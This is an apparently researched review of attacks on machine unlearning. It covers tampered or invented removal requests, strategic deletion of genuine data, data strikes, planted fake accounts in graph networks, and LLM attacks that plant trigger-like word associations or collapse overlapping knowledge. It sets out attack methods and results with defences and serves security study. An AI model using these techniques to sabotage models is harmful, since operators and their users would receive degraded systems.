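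Distance between parameters is also an awkward measure of harm. Suppose a linear classifier predicts "yes" when a weighted sum is positive and "no" otherwise. Doubling all its weights moves the parameters a long way without changing any prediction, while a much smaller move could change many predictions if many cases lie near the boundary. An attacker who moves the parameters halfway to a harmful target might therefore do half the harm of reaching it, nearly all of it or none.

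This makes some descriptions of the work too strong, at least for the sequential attack. In Iowa State University's *The Right to Be Forgotten*, co-author Mengdi Huai says malicious requests can "significantly degrade the performance of the unlearned model", though she also calls the attacks an initial step. The survey by Shafi K. P. and colleagues describes the one-batch and sequential attacks together and reports consistently high success rates, but those rates come from the one-batch tests, which counted how often the attacker caused a chosen error. The black-box tests, in which requests designed for one image classifier often worked on another, also used one batch, so they don't show that an attacker without access to the parameters could time a long series of requests.

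The attack's stealth is mostly assumed. Zhao and colleagues treat an attack as stealthy if it alters few requests by small amounts, but the main experiments don't include a detector or report how much accuracy changed after each update. Tampering with a deletion request could also leave obvious evidence. The data would still be there, and anyone who compared the original request with the operator's log would see that a removal had been recorded as a modification.

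The attack also requires a lot of access. The attacker has to read and rewrite other people's requests before the operator processes them, and in the white-box version must also know the model's current parameters at every step. A dishonest employee or someone who had broken into the request system might manage this, but they might also have simpler ways to damage the model. Someone who can only file their own requests could not use this attack as it stands.

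The policy would also be hard to scale to large models because it takes the whole model as part of its input. A logistic regression on the 57 features in the Adult data has 58 parameters, while a large language model has billions. Zhang and colleagues needed 24 hours on a 12-core processor to train a similar policy for data with at most 30 features. Hardware has improved since 2019, but someone attacking a large model would still need a much shorter summary of its state, and the experiments don't test one.

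### Early or late

Studies of data poisoning give more detail about timing. The attackers in these studies alter incoming training data rather than submit removal requests, but the problem is similar because each update starts from the model produced by the previous one.

Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker does better by tampering heavily at the start. In their simulation, the victim was learning the centres of two groups of points, at −1 and 1, and the attacker wanted it to learn −3 and 3. Attackers who planned ahead made large early alterations, which quickly moved the model towards the target, and then needed only small ones to hold it there. A greedy attacker, who minimised the cost of each step separately, never made those large early alterations. Its total cost was 3,372, compared with 3,643 for no attack and about 1,265 for the planners. The pattern was similar on ten real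 datasets. In several of these, the planners had higher costs than the greedy attacker for roughly the first 50 of 300 steps and much lower costs after that.

This strategy may be a poor fit for a slow degradation attack, in which every update has to look harmless. An operator watching for unusually large changes would be most likely to notice the attack at the start, when the attacker needs to make the most progress. A strict limit on the size of each change would force the attacker to spread the damage over more updates.

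The best time to tamper also depends on whether the attacker wants to damage the final model or every model along the way. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) tested both goals on linear classifiers, measuring harm by test accuracy. The attackers had full knowledge of a stream of 400 examples and chose which to alter. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, attackers targeting the final model concentrated on the end of the stream. Those targeting every model mostly concentrated on the beginning, though on some datasets one of the attacks spread its changes more evenly. When the learning rate fell quickly, early examples had so much influence that both kinds of attacker concentrated on the beginning.

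This might carry over to unlearning under the error formula from the previous section. If each update multiplies earlier errors by a, an alteration made at request t is multiplied by aᵀ⁻ᵗ by the final request, T. Over 300 requests with a = 0.99, only about 5 per cent of the first alteration survives, so an attacker interested in the final model would do more damage by waiting. With a = 1.01, the first alteration grows about twentyfold, so starting at once would do more damage. Repair on retained data lowers a, so an attacker would have to keep tampering to maintain the damage.

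Cianfarani and Cohen prove that, with perfect retraining, a requester who knows the full training set gains nothing from watching the model between deletions, because they can work out the most damaging set of deletions at the start. This result applies to damage measured after the last deletion. An attacker who also wants the model to perform badly before then would still make the most harmful deletions first.

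*Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) measures how much the order of removals matters under approximate methods. In its experiment, Stable Diffusion unlearned the same 30 targets in five different orders, none of them intended to do harm. With SISS, an existing method, removal succeeded 74.7 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points between orders. With the paper's own method, the average was 90.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.8 points. Under both methods, order had much less effect on how well the images matched their prompts, a measure of utility.

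The operator can sometimes prevent an attacker from exploiting the order of requests. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) examines how processing order affects the outcome when several requests are already waiting and the operator, rather than the requesters, controls the order. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) computes a separate update for each request, always starting from the original model, then merges the updates. For 50 requests, the results were identical in the original, reversed and random orders. An attacker would gain nothing by rearranging these requests, but could still tamper with their contents.

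### Later attacks

No one appears to have published a replication of the sequential attack, and later studies mostly give the attacker a different role. In *Unlearn and Burn* (2024), the attacker submits altered data that look like a legitimate request and sharply reduces the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who poses as a normal user and sends a rapid burst of requests, so that the repeated updates make the model collapse. That attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters or other users' requests, but a burst is much easier to notice than a few alterations spread across 300 steps.

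An output-aware attacker, as *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) uses the term, sees only the model's outputs. This attacker would have to infer from them how much each request had changed the model, and small changes may be hard to distinguish from the effects of other people's requests.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues argue that existing attacks on unlearning handle multiple attack requests inefficiently and become unstable when the loss isn't convex. With their alternative, DDPA, an attacker looks for regions where the loss is approximately convex and plans the attack there. This could help with larger models, where Zhao and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, but it addresses an attack's efficiency and stability more than its timing.

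## How much harm can deleting genuine data do, even with perfect retraining?

Someone who can't intercept other people's requests can still ask an operator to remove true records that the model depends on, and even perfect unlearning doesn't protect against this. In experiments with retraining, attackers had to delete a very large share of the training data to lower overall accuracy much, but carefully selected deletions often caused the model to make a single mistake of the attacker's choice.

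### Two sources of harm

Let θ₀ be the original model, θᵤ the unlearned model, θᵣ the model that retraining would have produced, and g the error rate. Then

g(θᵤ) − g(θ₀) = [g(θᵣ) − g(θ₀)] + [g(θᵤ) − g(θᵣ)]

The rise in error after unlearning is the sum of the harm from losing useful data and the harm from the unlearning method. For example, if the error rate is 10 per cent at first and 15 per cent after unlearning, but would have been 12 per cent after retraining, then the lost data account for 2 percentage points and the method for 3. Exact unlearning makes the harm from the method zero on average but does not change the harm from losing the data. The harm from the method can also be negative, when an approximate method produces a more accurate model than retraining would.

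Zhao and colleagues prove that deleting |D_f| records from a dataset of N can move a perfectly retrained model's parameters by at most 2L|D_f| / (MN), where L is the greatest slope of the loss and M is its minimum curvature. The new parameters fit the retained data at least as well as the old ones did, so if they fit the full dataset worse, the deleted records must account for the difference. If the parameters have moved a distance d, that difference is at most L|D_f|d. But the curvature means that moving a distance d from the best fit to the full dataset raises the total loss by at least MNd²/2. Both can be true only if d is within the bound.

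Suppose a model is the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 10, fitted with squared loss. The loss's slope never exceeds 20 and its curvature is always 2, so deleting ten records can move the mean by at most 2 × 20 × 10 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.2. The true worst case is half that. If ten values are 10 and the rest are 0, deleting those ten moves the mean from 0.1 to 0.

The assumptions are strict. Neural networks don't have a minimum curvature, and no loss can satisfy both conditions over an unlimited range of parameters, because a curve that always bends upwards by some minimum amount eventually gets steeper than any fixed limit. The example avoids this problem because the mean can't leave the range from 0 to 10. The bound can also be too loose to help. With L = 1, if 300 of the 23,374 records in the Adult dataset are deleted, the bound limits the change in the parameters to 0.26 when M is 0.1, but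 only to 26 when M is 0.001.

The formula's limit on damage depends on the number of deletions but not on their timing. A hundred deletions spread over a year have the same limit as a hundred on one day, so going slowly may help an attacker avoid notice but doesn't raise that limit.

### The most damaging deletions

Cianfarani and Cohen study how much damage the most harmful choice of deletions can do. Their theory assumes the operator always retrains perfectly, so all the damage comes from lost data. They call the increase in the model's error after a fixed number of deletions "requester utility".

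They compare adaptive requesters with nonadaptive ones, who see only the first model. They also compare individual requesters with collective ones, who here know the full training set. An individual requester represents people who decide alone. It scores each record based on that record and the models released so far, not on the rest of the training data, and the record with the highest score is deleted first.

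The learning problem is deliberately simple. Every case belongs to one of several groups, and all cases in a group have the same yes-or-no label. The number of training records from each group varies at random around its expected value. The best learner memorises the label of every group in the data and guesses for any missing group, so it gets half of that group's cases wrong. Deleting some of a group's records therefore changes nothing, but deleting the last one adds an error equal to half the group's share of future cases.

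This turns the attack into a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of fitting the most valuable items into a bag that can hold only so much weight. Each group is an item. Its weight is the number of deletions needed to remove it, and its value is its share of future cases. In this invented example, a training set of 100 records includes five small groups:

| Group | Share of future cases | Training records | Error added if all are deleted |
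|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 5 points |
| B | 6% | 3 | 3 points |
| C | 5% | 7 | 2.5 points |
| D | 4% | 3 | 2 points |
| E | 3% | 4 | 1.5 points |

An attacker could use ten deletions to remove either group A, which adds 5 points of error, or groups B, D and E, which adds 6.5 points. B is the best target because it is fairly common but happens to have few records in the training data. Ten random deletions would probably do no harm, since the chance that they include all three of B's records is less than one in a thousand.

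The damage also comes in jumps. The first two deletions from B have no effect, and the third raises the error rate by 3 points. To degrade the model slowly, an attacker would have to choose groups so small that losing any one of them would hardly change the error rate.

A collective requester knows how many records each group has and can solve the knapsack problem directly. An individual requester knows only the expected numbers, and has to solve a version in which the number of records in a group is uncertain until that group is chosen.

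Cianfarani and Cohen prove that this knowledge can let a collective requester do at least 1.5 times as much damage as an individual requester. Their example has two equally common groups and allows enough deletions to remove half the expected number of records. In a large dataset, each group has about an even chance of being small enough to delete. The collective requester fails only if both groups are too big, so it succeeds three times in four. The individual requester must guess which group to delete and succeeds half the time. Success adds 25 points of error, so the expected damage is 18.75 points for the collective requester and 12.5 for the individual.

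Watching the model helps an individual requester less. After deleting one group, an adaptive requester knows how many deletions remain and can choose a larger or smaller group next. The best example Cianfarani and Cohen found by computer search gives a ratio of about 1.064. For collective requesters the ratio is exactly 1, since they can plan everything in advance.

The true advantages could be larger than these ratios, which are lower bounds. But the attacker can delete half of the expected dataset in one example and 80 per cent in the other, so we can infer little from them about the harm a few hundred requests could do to a large model.

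### Shapley values and the image experiments

Finding the best deletions for a real dataset is probably infeasible, so Cianfarani and Cohen rank records by their Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Imagine adding the training records one at a time in a random order and retraining after each. A record's Shapley value is the average increase in accuracy when it joins, over all possible orders. In symbols, for record j in a dataset of n records,

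φⱼ = (1/n) Σ [h(S ∪ {j}) − h(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where h is the accuracy of a model trained on a given set of records, the sum covers every set S that leaves out j, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S.

Shapley values can mislead an attacker when records duplicate one another. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that ranking records by these values isn't always optimal, using a dataset with one record from group a, which makes up a third of future cases, and two from group b, which makes up the rest. The record from a always adds 1/6 to accuracy. A record from b adds 1/3 if it comes before the other and nothing if it comes after, so its average is also 1/6. All three records rank equally, but an attacker who can delete only one does harm only by deleting the record from a. Once one record from b is deleted, the value of the other doubles to 1/3, so an attacker who recalculates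 the values after each deletion has much better information.

The experiments used a ResNet18 image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object. Exact Shapley values would require too much computation, so Cianfarani and Cohen approximated them with a simpler classifier that compares each picture with its ten nearest neighbours. They deleted 1,000 pictures in each of nine rounds, retrained after each round, and averaged the results of four trials.

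The original model was about 88 per cent accurate. Deleting pictures at random reduced this to 83.2 per cent, and deleting them in order of Shapley value reduced it to 81.6 per cent. When the attacker recalculated the Shapley values as pictures were deleted, accuracy fell to 62.7 per cent.

This is consistent with the theorem that collective requesters gain nothing from adaptivity, because the theorem is about the best possible requester and a single Shapley ranking is only a rule of thumb. Recalculating the ranking corrects for duplicates, but an attacker who had the training data could do that by simulating the retraining, then submit the whole list of deletions without seeing the operator's updated models.

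This is one of the few experiments with both an attacker and a series of updates. The strongest attack reduced accuracy by an average of about 2.8 points per thousand deletions, so the effect of a single deletion would usually be far too small to notice. But the attack had to delete more than a third of the training set to do this much damage. The requester could also pick any picture in the dataset, whereas real people can withdraw only their own data, so a group would have to recruit the owners of the valuable records.

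Two other requesters represent more ordinary motives. One deletes the pictures that the model classifies most confidently, as people might if they didn't want it to classify them correctly. The other starts with the pictures most exposed to membership inference, as people worried about privacy might. Both left accuracy between 81.6 and 84 per cent, and recalculating their rankings made almost no difference. So honest requests can be far from random without doing much more damage than random ones. An individual version of the Shapley requester, which estimated values from a separate set of pictures, did less damage than random deletion, probably because its estimates were too noisy.

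When the operator used approximate methods, the results depended on the method. Relabel, which gives the forget set random labels and then trains the model further, produced a pattern similar to retraining. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original, except on the forget set. Under SCRUB, the fixed Shapley ranking didn't reduce accuracy after 9,000 deletions, and the adaptive version had a much smaller effect than under retraining. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that some approximate methods may resist adaptive requesters better. Another possible explanation is that SCRUB's copy keeps some of what the original learned from the deleted pictures. A model retrained without those pictures is less accurate, so high accuracy after unlearning isn't evidence that the method removed their influence.

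Cianfarani and Cohen call these results a proof of concept, since they tested one network on one dataset and did not let the operator respond, for example by collecting new data to replace what was lost.

### Forcing a chosen mistake

An attacker may care about only one prediction, such as whether a particular application succeeds. In Zhao and colleagues' separate one-batch attack, the attacker selects genuine training records whose removal should make the model misclassify a chosen test case.

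The attacker assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each record they could ask to remove, then uses a steep S-shaped curve to push each weight towards "keep" or "delete". They estimate how these deletions would change the model and adjust the weights to make the chosen mistake more likely. They then request the removal of every record whose final weight is at least 0.5. Without the curve, the attacker would have to search through an enormous number of combinations of records.

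On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 74 to 82 per cent of the time against four approximate methods, compared with 4 to 10 per cent for random deletions. Against SISA, which retrains the affected parts of the system, it succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random deletions. The SISA result matters most here because SISA makes no approximate corrections that could have caused the mistakes. The attack was only a little less successful against SISA than against the other methods, which suggests that most of its success came from the choice of which data to delete.

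On Diabetes, a dataset of health survey responses, the attack beat random deletions by a smaller margin. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time against SISA, compared with 47 per cent for random deletions. Retraining alone may have been enough to change many borderline predictions. In either test, overall accuracy could have stayed almost the same.

Duplicates protect the model in this setting too. When Zhao and colleagues grouped similar training records and kept only 10 per cent of each group, removing the same number of records caused more mistakes than when they kept 50 per cent.

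The experiment tested a single batch, but its SISA result is relevant to slow attacks. Because order and timing don't matter under exact unlearning, an attacker who fixed the list in advance could submit it over several months and expect the same result, provided that the operator didn't add new data in the meantime. (Whether exact methods keep their guarantees against adaptive requesters is a separate question.)

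### When the method causes the loss

*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an "Unlearning Usability Attack" in which removing at most 1 per cent of the training data cuts accuracy by up to 50 per cent. The paper's results suggest that the unlearning methods cause this drop, rather than the loss of a few genuine records essential to the model.

The attacker first makes a small set of synthetic images using dataset condensation, which adjusts the images until their average features, as computed by many different networks, match those of a much larger set of real images. The attacker contributes the condensed images as training data and later asks the operator to remove them. The request is crafted, but it covers exactly what the attacker contributed, so it would pass a check against stored fingerprints of the training data. *Unlearn and Burn*, by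 contrast, tests requests to remove data that were never in the training set. The condensed images are also useful for training, and none of the five poisoning detectors that Ma and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 flagged any of them.

The attacker doesn't need to know the model or the unlearning method. In the case most favourable to the attacker, they know all the training data because they are colluding with the model's developer. The table shows the results for that case on CIFAR-10, where the attacker withdrew 100 images, or 0.2 per cent of the data. Accuracy before unlearning was 89.5 per cent.

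| Unlearning method | Accuracy after removing ordinary images | Accuracy after removing condensed images |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac unlearning | 86.0% | 10.3% |
| Negative gradient | 89.4% | 69.8% |
| First-order | 89.3% | 67.4% |
| Second-order | 89.6% | 57.5% |

Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the parameter changes that the operator recorded when training on the unwanted data. It lowered the model's accuracy to chance level for ten classes, a bigger loss than the headline figure of 50 per cent. The negative gradient method uses gradient ascent, and the first- and second-order methods make one-step corrections.

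An attacker who knew nothing about other people's data did less damage, but still a good deal. To attack a model trained on digits against photographic backgrounds, the attacker condensed plain handwritten digits. Removing these condensed images, which made up 0.33 per cent of the training data, left accuracy at 69.3 per cent under the second-order method, compared with 98.2 per cent after removing ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 kinds of object, removing condensed images that made up 1 per cent of the data lowered accuracy by 5 to 22 points more than removing ordinary ones, depending on the method.

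All four methods are approximate, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that the attack works against exact unlearning. When they trained a CIFAR-10 model without the condensed images, it was 89.7 per cent accurate, slightly better than the model trained with them. The real images contained the same information, so an operator who retrained would have lost almost nothing. This is evidence against Ma and colleagues' argument that the model inevitably loses accuracy because unlearning deletes the knowledge condensed in the images. In the formula above, the first bracket is close to zero and the unlearning method causes nearly all the harm.

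The attack also removed all 100 images at once. If the attacker had withdrawn them one at a time, the second-order method's loss would have averaged about 0.3 points per request, but Ma and colleagues didn't test whether the loss would be spread that evenly. They did unlearn the same images repeatedly over several rounds, as a cautious operator might to make sure the data was gone. This usually reduced accuracy by less than 10 per cent for ordinary images and by more than 40 per cent for condensed ones.

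### Data strikes

People might also withdraw useful data openly, as a protest. In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data to pressure a company that depends on them. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes this as using the public's collective data as a bargaining chip.

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated protests in which users delete their ratings from film recommenders. They removed all the strikers' ratings, retrained the system, and measured how many of the films that users had rated highly appeared near the top of their recommendations. Strikers could still use the service but received the same recommendations as any new visitor, based on each film's average rating.

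In a dataset of a million ratings, the recommender system found 77.4 per cent of the well-liked films. After a random 30 per cent of users went on strike, it found 76.7 per cent. This drop of 0.7 points removed half the benefit of personalisation, because personalised recommendations had been only about 1.4 points better than simple averages. In a dataset 20 times as large, a strike by the same share of users removed 37 per cent of the benefit.

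Much of this loss fell on the strikers, who had given up their own personalised recommendations. For non-strikers, the benefit of personalisation fell by 25.4 per cent in the smaller dataset but only 4.2 per cent in the larger one. The loss to non-strikers is the better guide to sabotage, because it shows how much some people can damage a model for others by withdrawing their data. Vincent and colleagues think the larger dataset was more resilient because it contained more people with similar tastes. Non-strikers there didn't lose as much as those in the smaller dataset until 77 per cent of users had joined the strike.

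A strike by people with similar tastes could harm others who shared those tastes more than it harmed everyone else. When half the horror fans withdrew their ratings, the number of well-liked films that the system found for the other horror fans fell by 0.24 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent for non-fans. Strikes by the most active users did 1.84 times as much damage to non-strikers as expected from the number of ratings. But a strike by half the artists slightly improved recommendations for the other artists, so withdrawing data doesn't always make a model worse.

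A strike on a large service would need a huge number of people. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* puts 30 per cent of Netflix's users at about 55 million. The simulations also removed all the strikers' data at once and compared the models before and after, so they don't show what an operator would see if people joined over several months.

Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Leverage*, point out that deleting old data puts pressure on a company only if the law makes it retrain or delete its models regularly. Otherwise the company can keep using what the models have already learned. They cite one precedent, a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos along with the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

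Better unlearning would give both strikers and saboteurs more power. If a union of drivers and a rival company arranged for the same people to withdraw the same records, a perfect unlearning method would produce the same distribution of models in both cases, so the parameters would not reveal the motive. Vincent and colleagues say that different societies might interpret data poisoning as political dissent or sabotage, depending on the circumstances. Deletion is even harder to judge because it need not involve any deception. Cianfarani and Cohen add that people could coordinate their deletions to remove harmful behaviour from a model, in which case the intended change might be an improvement.

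## What do altered, invented or planted data add to the attack?

Crafted data let an attacker do much more damage with each request. Cianfarani and Cohen's strongest attacker had to delete 9,000 of 25,000 genuine pictures to reduce an image classifier's accuracy to 63 per cent. An attacker who can alter the pictures may do worse damage with ten. But this extra harm comes almost entirely from approximate unlearning methods, so retraining would usually prevent it. Most of the experiments also tested a single batch of removals, so they don't show whether an attacker could do this damage slowly.

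Altered data are real training records that the attacker changes before asking for their removal. Invented data were never in the training set. The attacker adds planted data to the training set in order to have them deleted later.

### Subtracting something that was never there

In the earlier example, the model stores the mean of 2, 4 and 9. To remove the 9, the operator computes (15 − 9)/2 = 3, the mean of the other two records. If someone asks to remove a 13 that was never in the data, and the operator doesn't check, the same formula gives (15 − 13)/2 = 1, which is lower than any real record. Removing real records always leaves a mean between 2 and 9, because it is still an average of real records, but removing an invented record can move it to any value.

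Something similar happens in larger models. When training ends, the records' pulls on the parameters roughly cancel out. If the operator removes a real record's pull, the model moves to where the remaining pulls balance, but removing a pull that was never there moves the model away from a balance that was already correct.

Unfamiliar records can also change the model more than familiar ones, because gradient ascent gives more weight to examples that the model predicts with less confidence. In logistic regression, if an attacker alters a training image so that the predicted probability of its label falls from 0.99 to 0.5, its effect becomes 50 times as large. Neural networks don't follow this rule exactly, but it helps explain why small alterations can matter so much.

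Retraining avoids both problems, because deleting an invented record from the dataset changes nothing, and deleting a planted one produces the model that would have existed without it. The main exception is the attack in which planted records cancel the effect of other, harmful ones. Retraining without the cancelling records leaves the harmful ones in place.

### Altering a handful of images

*Unlearn and Burn* tests altered images against classifiers that unlearn by gradient ascent. The attacker starts with 10 to 100 real training images and adjusts their pixels to increase the model's loss on retained data after it unlearns the images. The altered images look almost identical to the originals. The table shows how far test accuracy fell, in percentage points, compared with removing the unaltered images. Each figure averages five sets of images and uses the most damaging attack settings the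 researchers found.

| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 62.4 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| 50 | 80.8 | 14.2 | 86.2 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 10.1 | 88.3 | 23.7 |

The white-box attack left the CIFAR-10 classifier almost useless whatever the size of the request. Training on retained data during the unlearning didn't help much. In the worst cases, accuracy on retained data still fell by at least 89 points. (The paper's abstract says that the black-box attack cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.5 per cent, but the largest fall in its detailed results is 38 points.)

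The black-box method still needs the model's loss on retained data after it unlearns each trial version of the images. On a real service, every trial would be another removal request, so the attacker would probably have to test the images on a copy of the model. This can work, as ten images designed for a separately trained classifier reduced the target classifier's accuracy on retained data by 48 points on average, although 100 images reduced it by only 4.

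Invented data also worked. When the researchers started the black-box attack from random pixels instead of training images, requests to remove ten of the resulting images reduced accuracy on retained data by 67 points. Requests to remove ten pictures from a different dataset reduced it by 31 points. Checks against the training data would probably catch such requests, but subtly altered images evaded most of the filters the researchers tried.

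They propose that the operator find the closest match to each submitted image among the stored training images and unlearn that instead, so the altered pixels never reach the model. This requires keeping the training data. Even if every match is correct, unlearning by gradient ascent leaves a good deal of risk, because attackers can still choose which genuine images to submit. Among 3,000 random selections of ten genuine images, the most damaging raised the error on retained data to 30.9 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for an ordinary selection.

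Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, consider a service that could not use this remedy. A cloud company hosts the model but has no training data, so people who want their data removed must upload them again. The attacker is one of these people and can query the model for its predicted probabilities. Hu and colleagues call it over-unlearning when removing altered data reduces accuracy more than removing the same data unaltered would.

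The simpler attack blends each image submitted for removal with one from another class, so that the model also unlearns some of that second class. On CIFAR-10, blending cats into 2,000 pictures of aeroplanes lowered accuracy on cats by up to 8.1 points. The attack had little effect with other classes and none on two harder datasets.

The stronger attack changes each image until the model is almost undecided about its label or only just gets it wrong. On CIFAR-10, the model was 79.3 per cent accurate overall after unlearning 400 unaltered aeroplanes, a tenth of that class, and about 73.5 per cent accurate after unlearning altered ones. Nearly all of that loss came from aeroplanes, on which accuracy fell from 81.7 to about 29.5 per cent. With 2,000 altered images, it fell to about 2 per cent. The attacker could also influence which wrong label the model gave the aeroplanes. In one test, the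 model had originally recognised 878 aeroplanes. After the attack, it labelled 378 of them as cats, compared with 5 after ordinary unlearning.

The damage varied a lot between models and datasets. A different network lost only 1 to 2.5 points overall from 400 altered images, and the loss on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was at most 0.6 points. The unattacked classifiers were fairly weak, with test accuracies between 51 and 80 per cent, so the results may not apply to better ones.

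Hu and colleagues suggest that the company hosting the model could store hashes, which are short fingerprints, of the training images and reject any removal request whose image doesn't match. But an honest person's phone or email program may have changed the picture slightly by compressing it, and rejecting that request could break the law. The hashes could also reveal who was in the training data. Hu and colleagues also recommend monitoring the deployed model's performance, which would help most if the company measured each class separately.

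### Planting data to delete later

Some systems accept only requests to remove data they already hold. A social network, for example, will delete an account for its owner but won't delete someone else's account or one that doesn't exist. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows how an attacker could get around this by opening fake accounts, waiting for the operator to train a model on them, and then closing them.

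They attack graph neural networks, which classify each node in a network (such as an account) using its own features and those of its neighbours. The attacker has three aims:

- The model should become much less accurate when the operator unlearns the planted nodes.
- It should work normally before that.
- It should keep working when the operator unlearns other people's nodes.

The attacker can see the whole network and invent the features, labels and connections of the planted nodes. They have no access to the model, so they train a substitute and simulate the unlearning on it. They then adjust the planted nodes to maximize the simulated damage while limiting the damage from ordinary removals.

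In the main experiments, planted nodes equalled 5 per cent of the original number of nodes, with at most five connections each. The table gives accuracy before and after removal on four standard datasets. GIF and CEU are unlearning methods that use influence functions.

| Dataset | Ordinary nodes, GIF | Planted nodes, GIF | Planted nodes, CEU | Planted nodes, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
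| Cora | 85.0% → 84.6% | 81.6% → 61.0% | 79.0% → 58.0% | 82.6% → 47.9% |
| Citeseer | 73.6% → 72.0% | 73.8% → 20.7% | 72.7% → 22.8% | 73.5% → 41.4% |
| Pubmed | 83.1% → 81.8% | 83.5% → 24.4% | 81.0% → 21.5% | 82.8% → 68.0% |
| Flickr | 43.6% → 43.5% | 43.2% → 28.6% | 43.2% → 28.6% | 43.2% → 30.1% |

The attack achieves the first aim on every dataset and mostly achieves the second. On Cora, however, planting the nodes lowered performance under GIF by about 3 points before any deletions, a drop that a careful operator might notice.

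Without the third aim, an ordinary removal request could set off the damage early. When Zhang and colleagues dropped this aim on Citeseer, unlearning an ordinary node reduced the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.738 to 0.652. With the aim included, the score fell only to 0.729.

Randomly chosen planted nodes can do much of the harm that carefully designed ones do. On Cora with gradient ascent, planting and then removing random nodes lowered performance by 31 points, compared with 35 for designed nodes. On Pubmed with CEU, the drop was 41 points for random nodes and 60 for designed ones. Some of these unlearning methods seem fragile whenever the removed nodes are unusual, so innocent people who close unusual accounts might do some of the same damage.

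Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of planted nodes from 1 to 9 per cent and found that the harm levelled off once the share reached about 5 per cent. On a network with a million accounts, that would mean 50,000 fake ones. The researchers removed the planted nodes together and did not test a series of deletions.

An attacker who plants data usually has to decide what to damage before the operator trains the model. DDPA, the attack in Zhou and colleagues' *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2025), removes this restriction. The attacker plants several groups of records, each of which would move the model's parameters in a different direction if the operator unlearned it. The attacker later chooses a target and requests the combination of removals that moves the model towards it.

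Suppose a model has only two parameters. The attacker plants three groups of records whose removal would push the model in directions 120 degrees apart, one of them due east and another roughly north-west. Removing two records from the north-western group for every one from the eastern group cancels the east–west movement and moves the model due north. Other ratios and combinations move it in other directions. Two groups wouldn't be enough, because the attacker can delete records but can't reverse a push by putting them back.

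DDPA spreads its groups as evenly as possible by arranging them in a regular simplex, the equivalent of an equilateral triangle in more dimensions. But n groups can steer the model in at most n − 1 independent directions. Covering every direction for a network with a million parameters would take more than a million groups, so a realistic attacker could reach only a small fraction of possible targets.

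This attack is the best suited to slow degradation, because the attacker can keep steering the model with further requests until the planted records run out. The attacker needs to know the architecture, the training process and the current parameters, but doesn't need anyone else's training data. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* measures how often the attack succeeds, but not whether each update along the way would look harmless.

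### Requests to language models

A removal request to a language model may contain a long passage of mostly ordinary words. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, show that an attacker can exploit this by submitting text in which some common, harmless words appear more often than usual. The model then learns to associate those words with forgetting. When other people use them in ordinary prompts, the model behaves as if they had asked about the removed subject.

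The attack works because fine-tuning doesn't reliably separate the words that identify a subject from the words that happen to surround it. If a word appears in 10 per cent of both the forget set and the retained data, it gives the model no clue about when to forget. If an attacker raises its frequency in the forget set to 60 per cent, it becomes a useful clue because it is now six times as common there as in the retained data. Promptfoo's vulnerability catalogue entry *Stealthy Unlearning Degradation* (2025) lists Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral 0.3 (7 billion) as affected.

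Honest requests can cause a milder version of this problem. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes models that misbehave when a general-knowledge question contains words from the forget set. It compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, with the forgotten words as an accidental trigger. Its remedy adds a little random noise to the model's internal representations of retained questions during training, to make the model less sensitive to individual words.

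Ren and colleagues propose a different remedy, scope-aware unlearning, which adds a term to the unlearning objective that encourages the model to forget only the requested subject. An operator can use it without inspecting or cleaning the submitted text. The attack they describe uses a single manipulated request, so their work doesn't show whether an attacker could build up the association gradually.

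An attacker may not need to change the text. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, damage a model's knowledge of one entity by requesting the removal of others. The requests name real entities that the attacker is allowed to have removed, and they don't mention the target. The model still passes the operator's usual check that the requested entities are gone.

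This is possible because a language model represents more things than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap. Changing the parameters to remove one entity also disturbs others that use the same directions. Li and colleagues look for removable entities whose representations closely match the target's in at least one layer. They exclude entities that overlap with almost everything, since removing those would damage the model too broadly.

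The entities to remove came from a pool of 100,000. The target entities came from three datasets covering general facts, medical terms and demographic groups. A separate language model rated the answers from 0 to 1 for factual correctness. Before the attack, the target models averaged 0.83 to 0.93 on the target entities. Afterwards, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.33 to 0.57 lower, and a Qwen model with 7 billion scored 0.15 to 0.36 lower.

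On average, the score for targets fell by 0.331 and the score for unrelated entities by 0.082. Requests to forget the same number of randomly chosen entities reduced these scores by only 0.052 and 0.027. This is good evidence that the choice of entities matters, though Li and colleagues matched the requests by size but not by how thoroughly the model forgot the entities. If it forgot the random ones less completely, the comparison exaggerates the advantage of choosing entities carefully.

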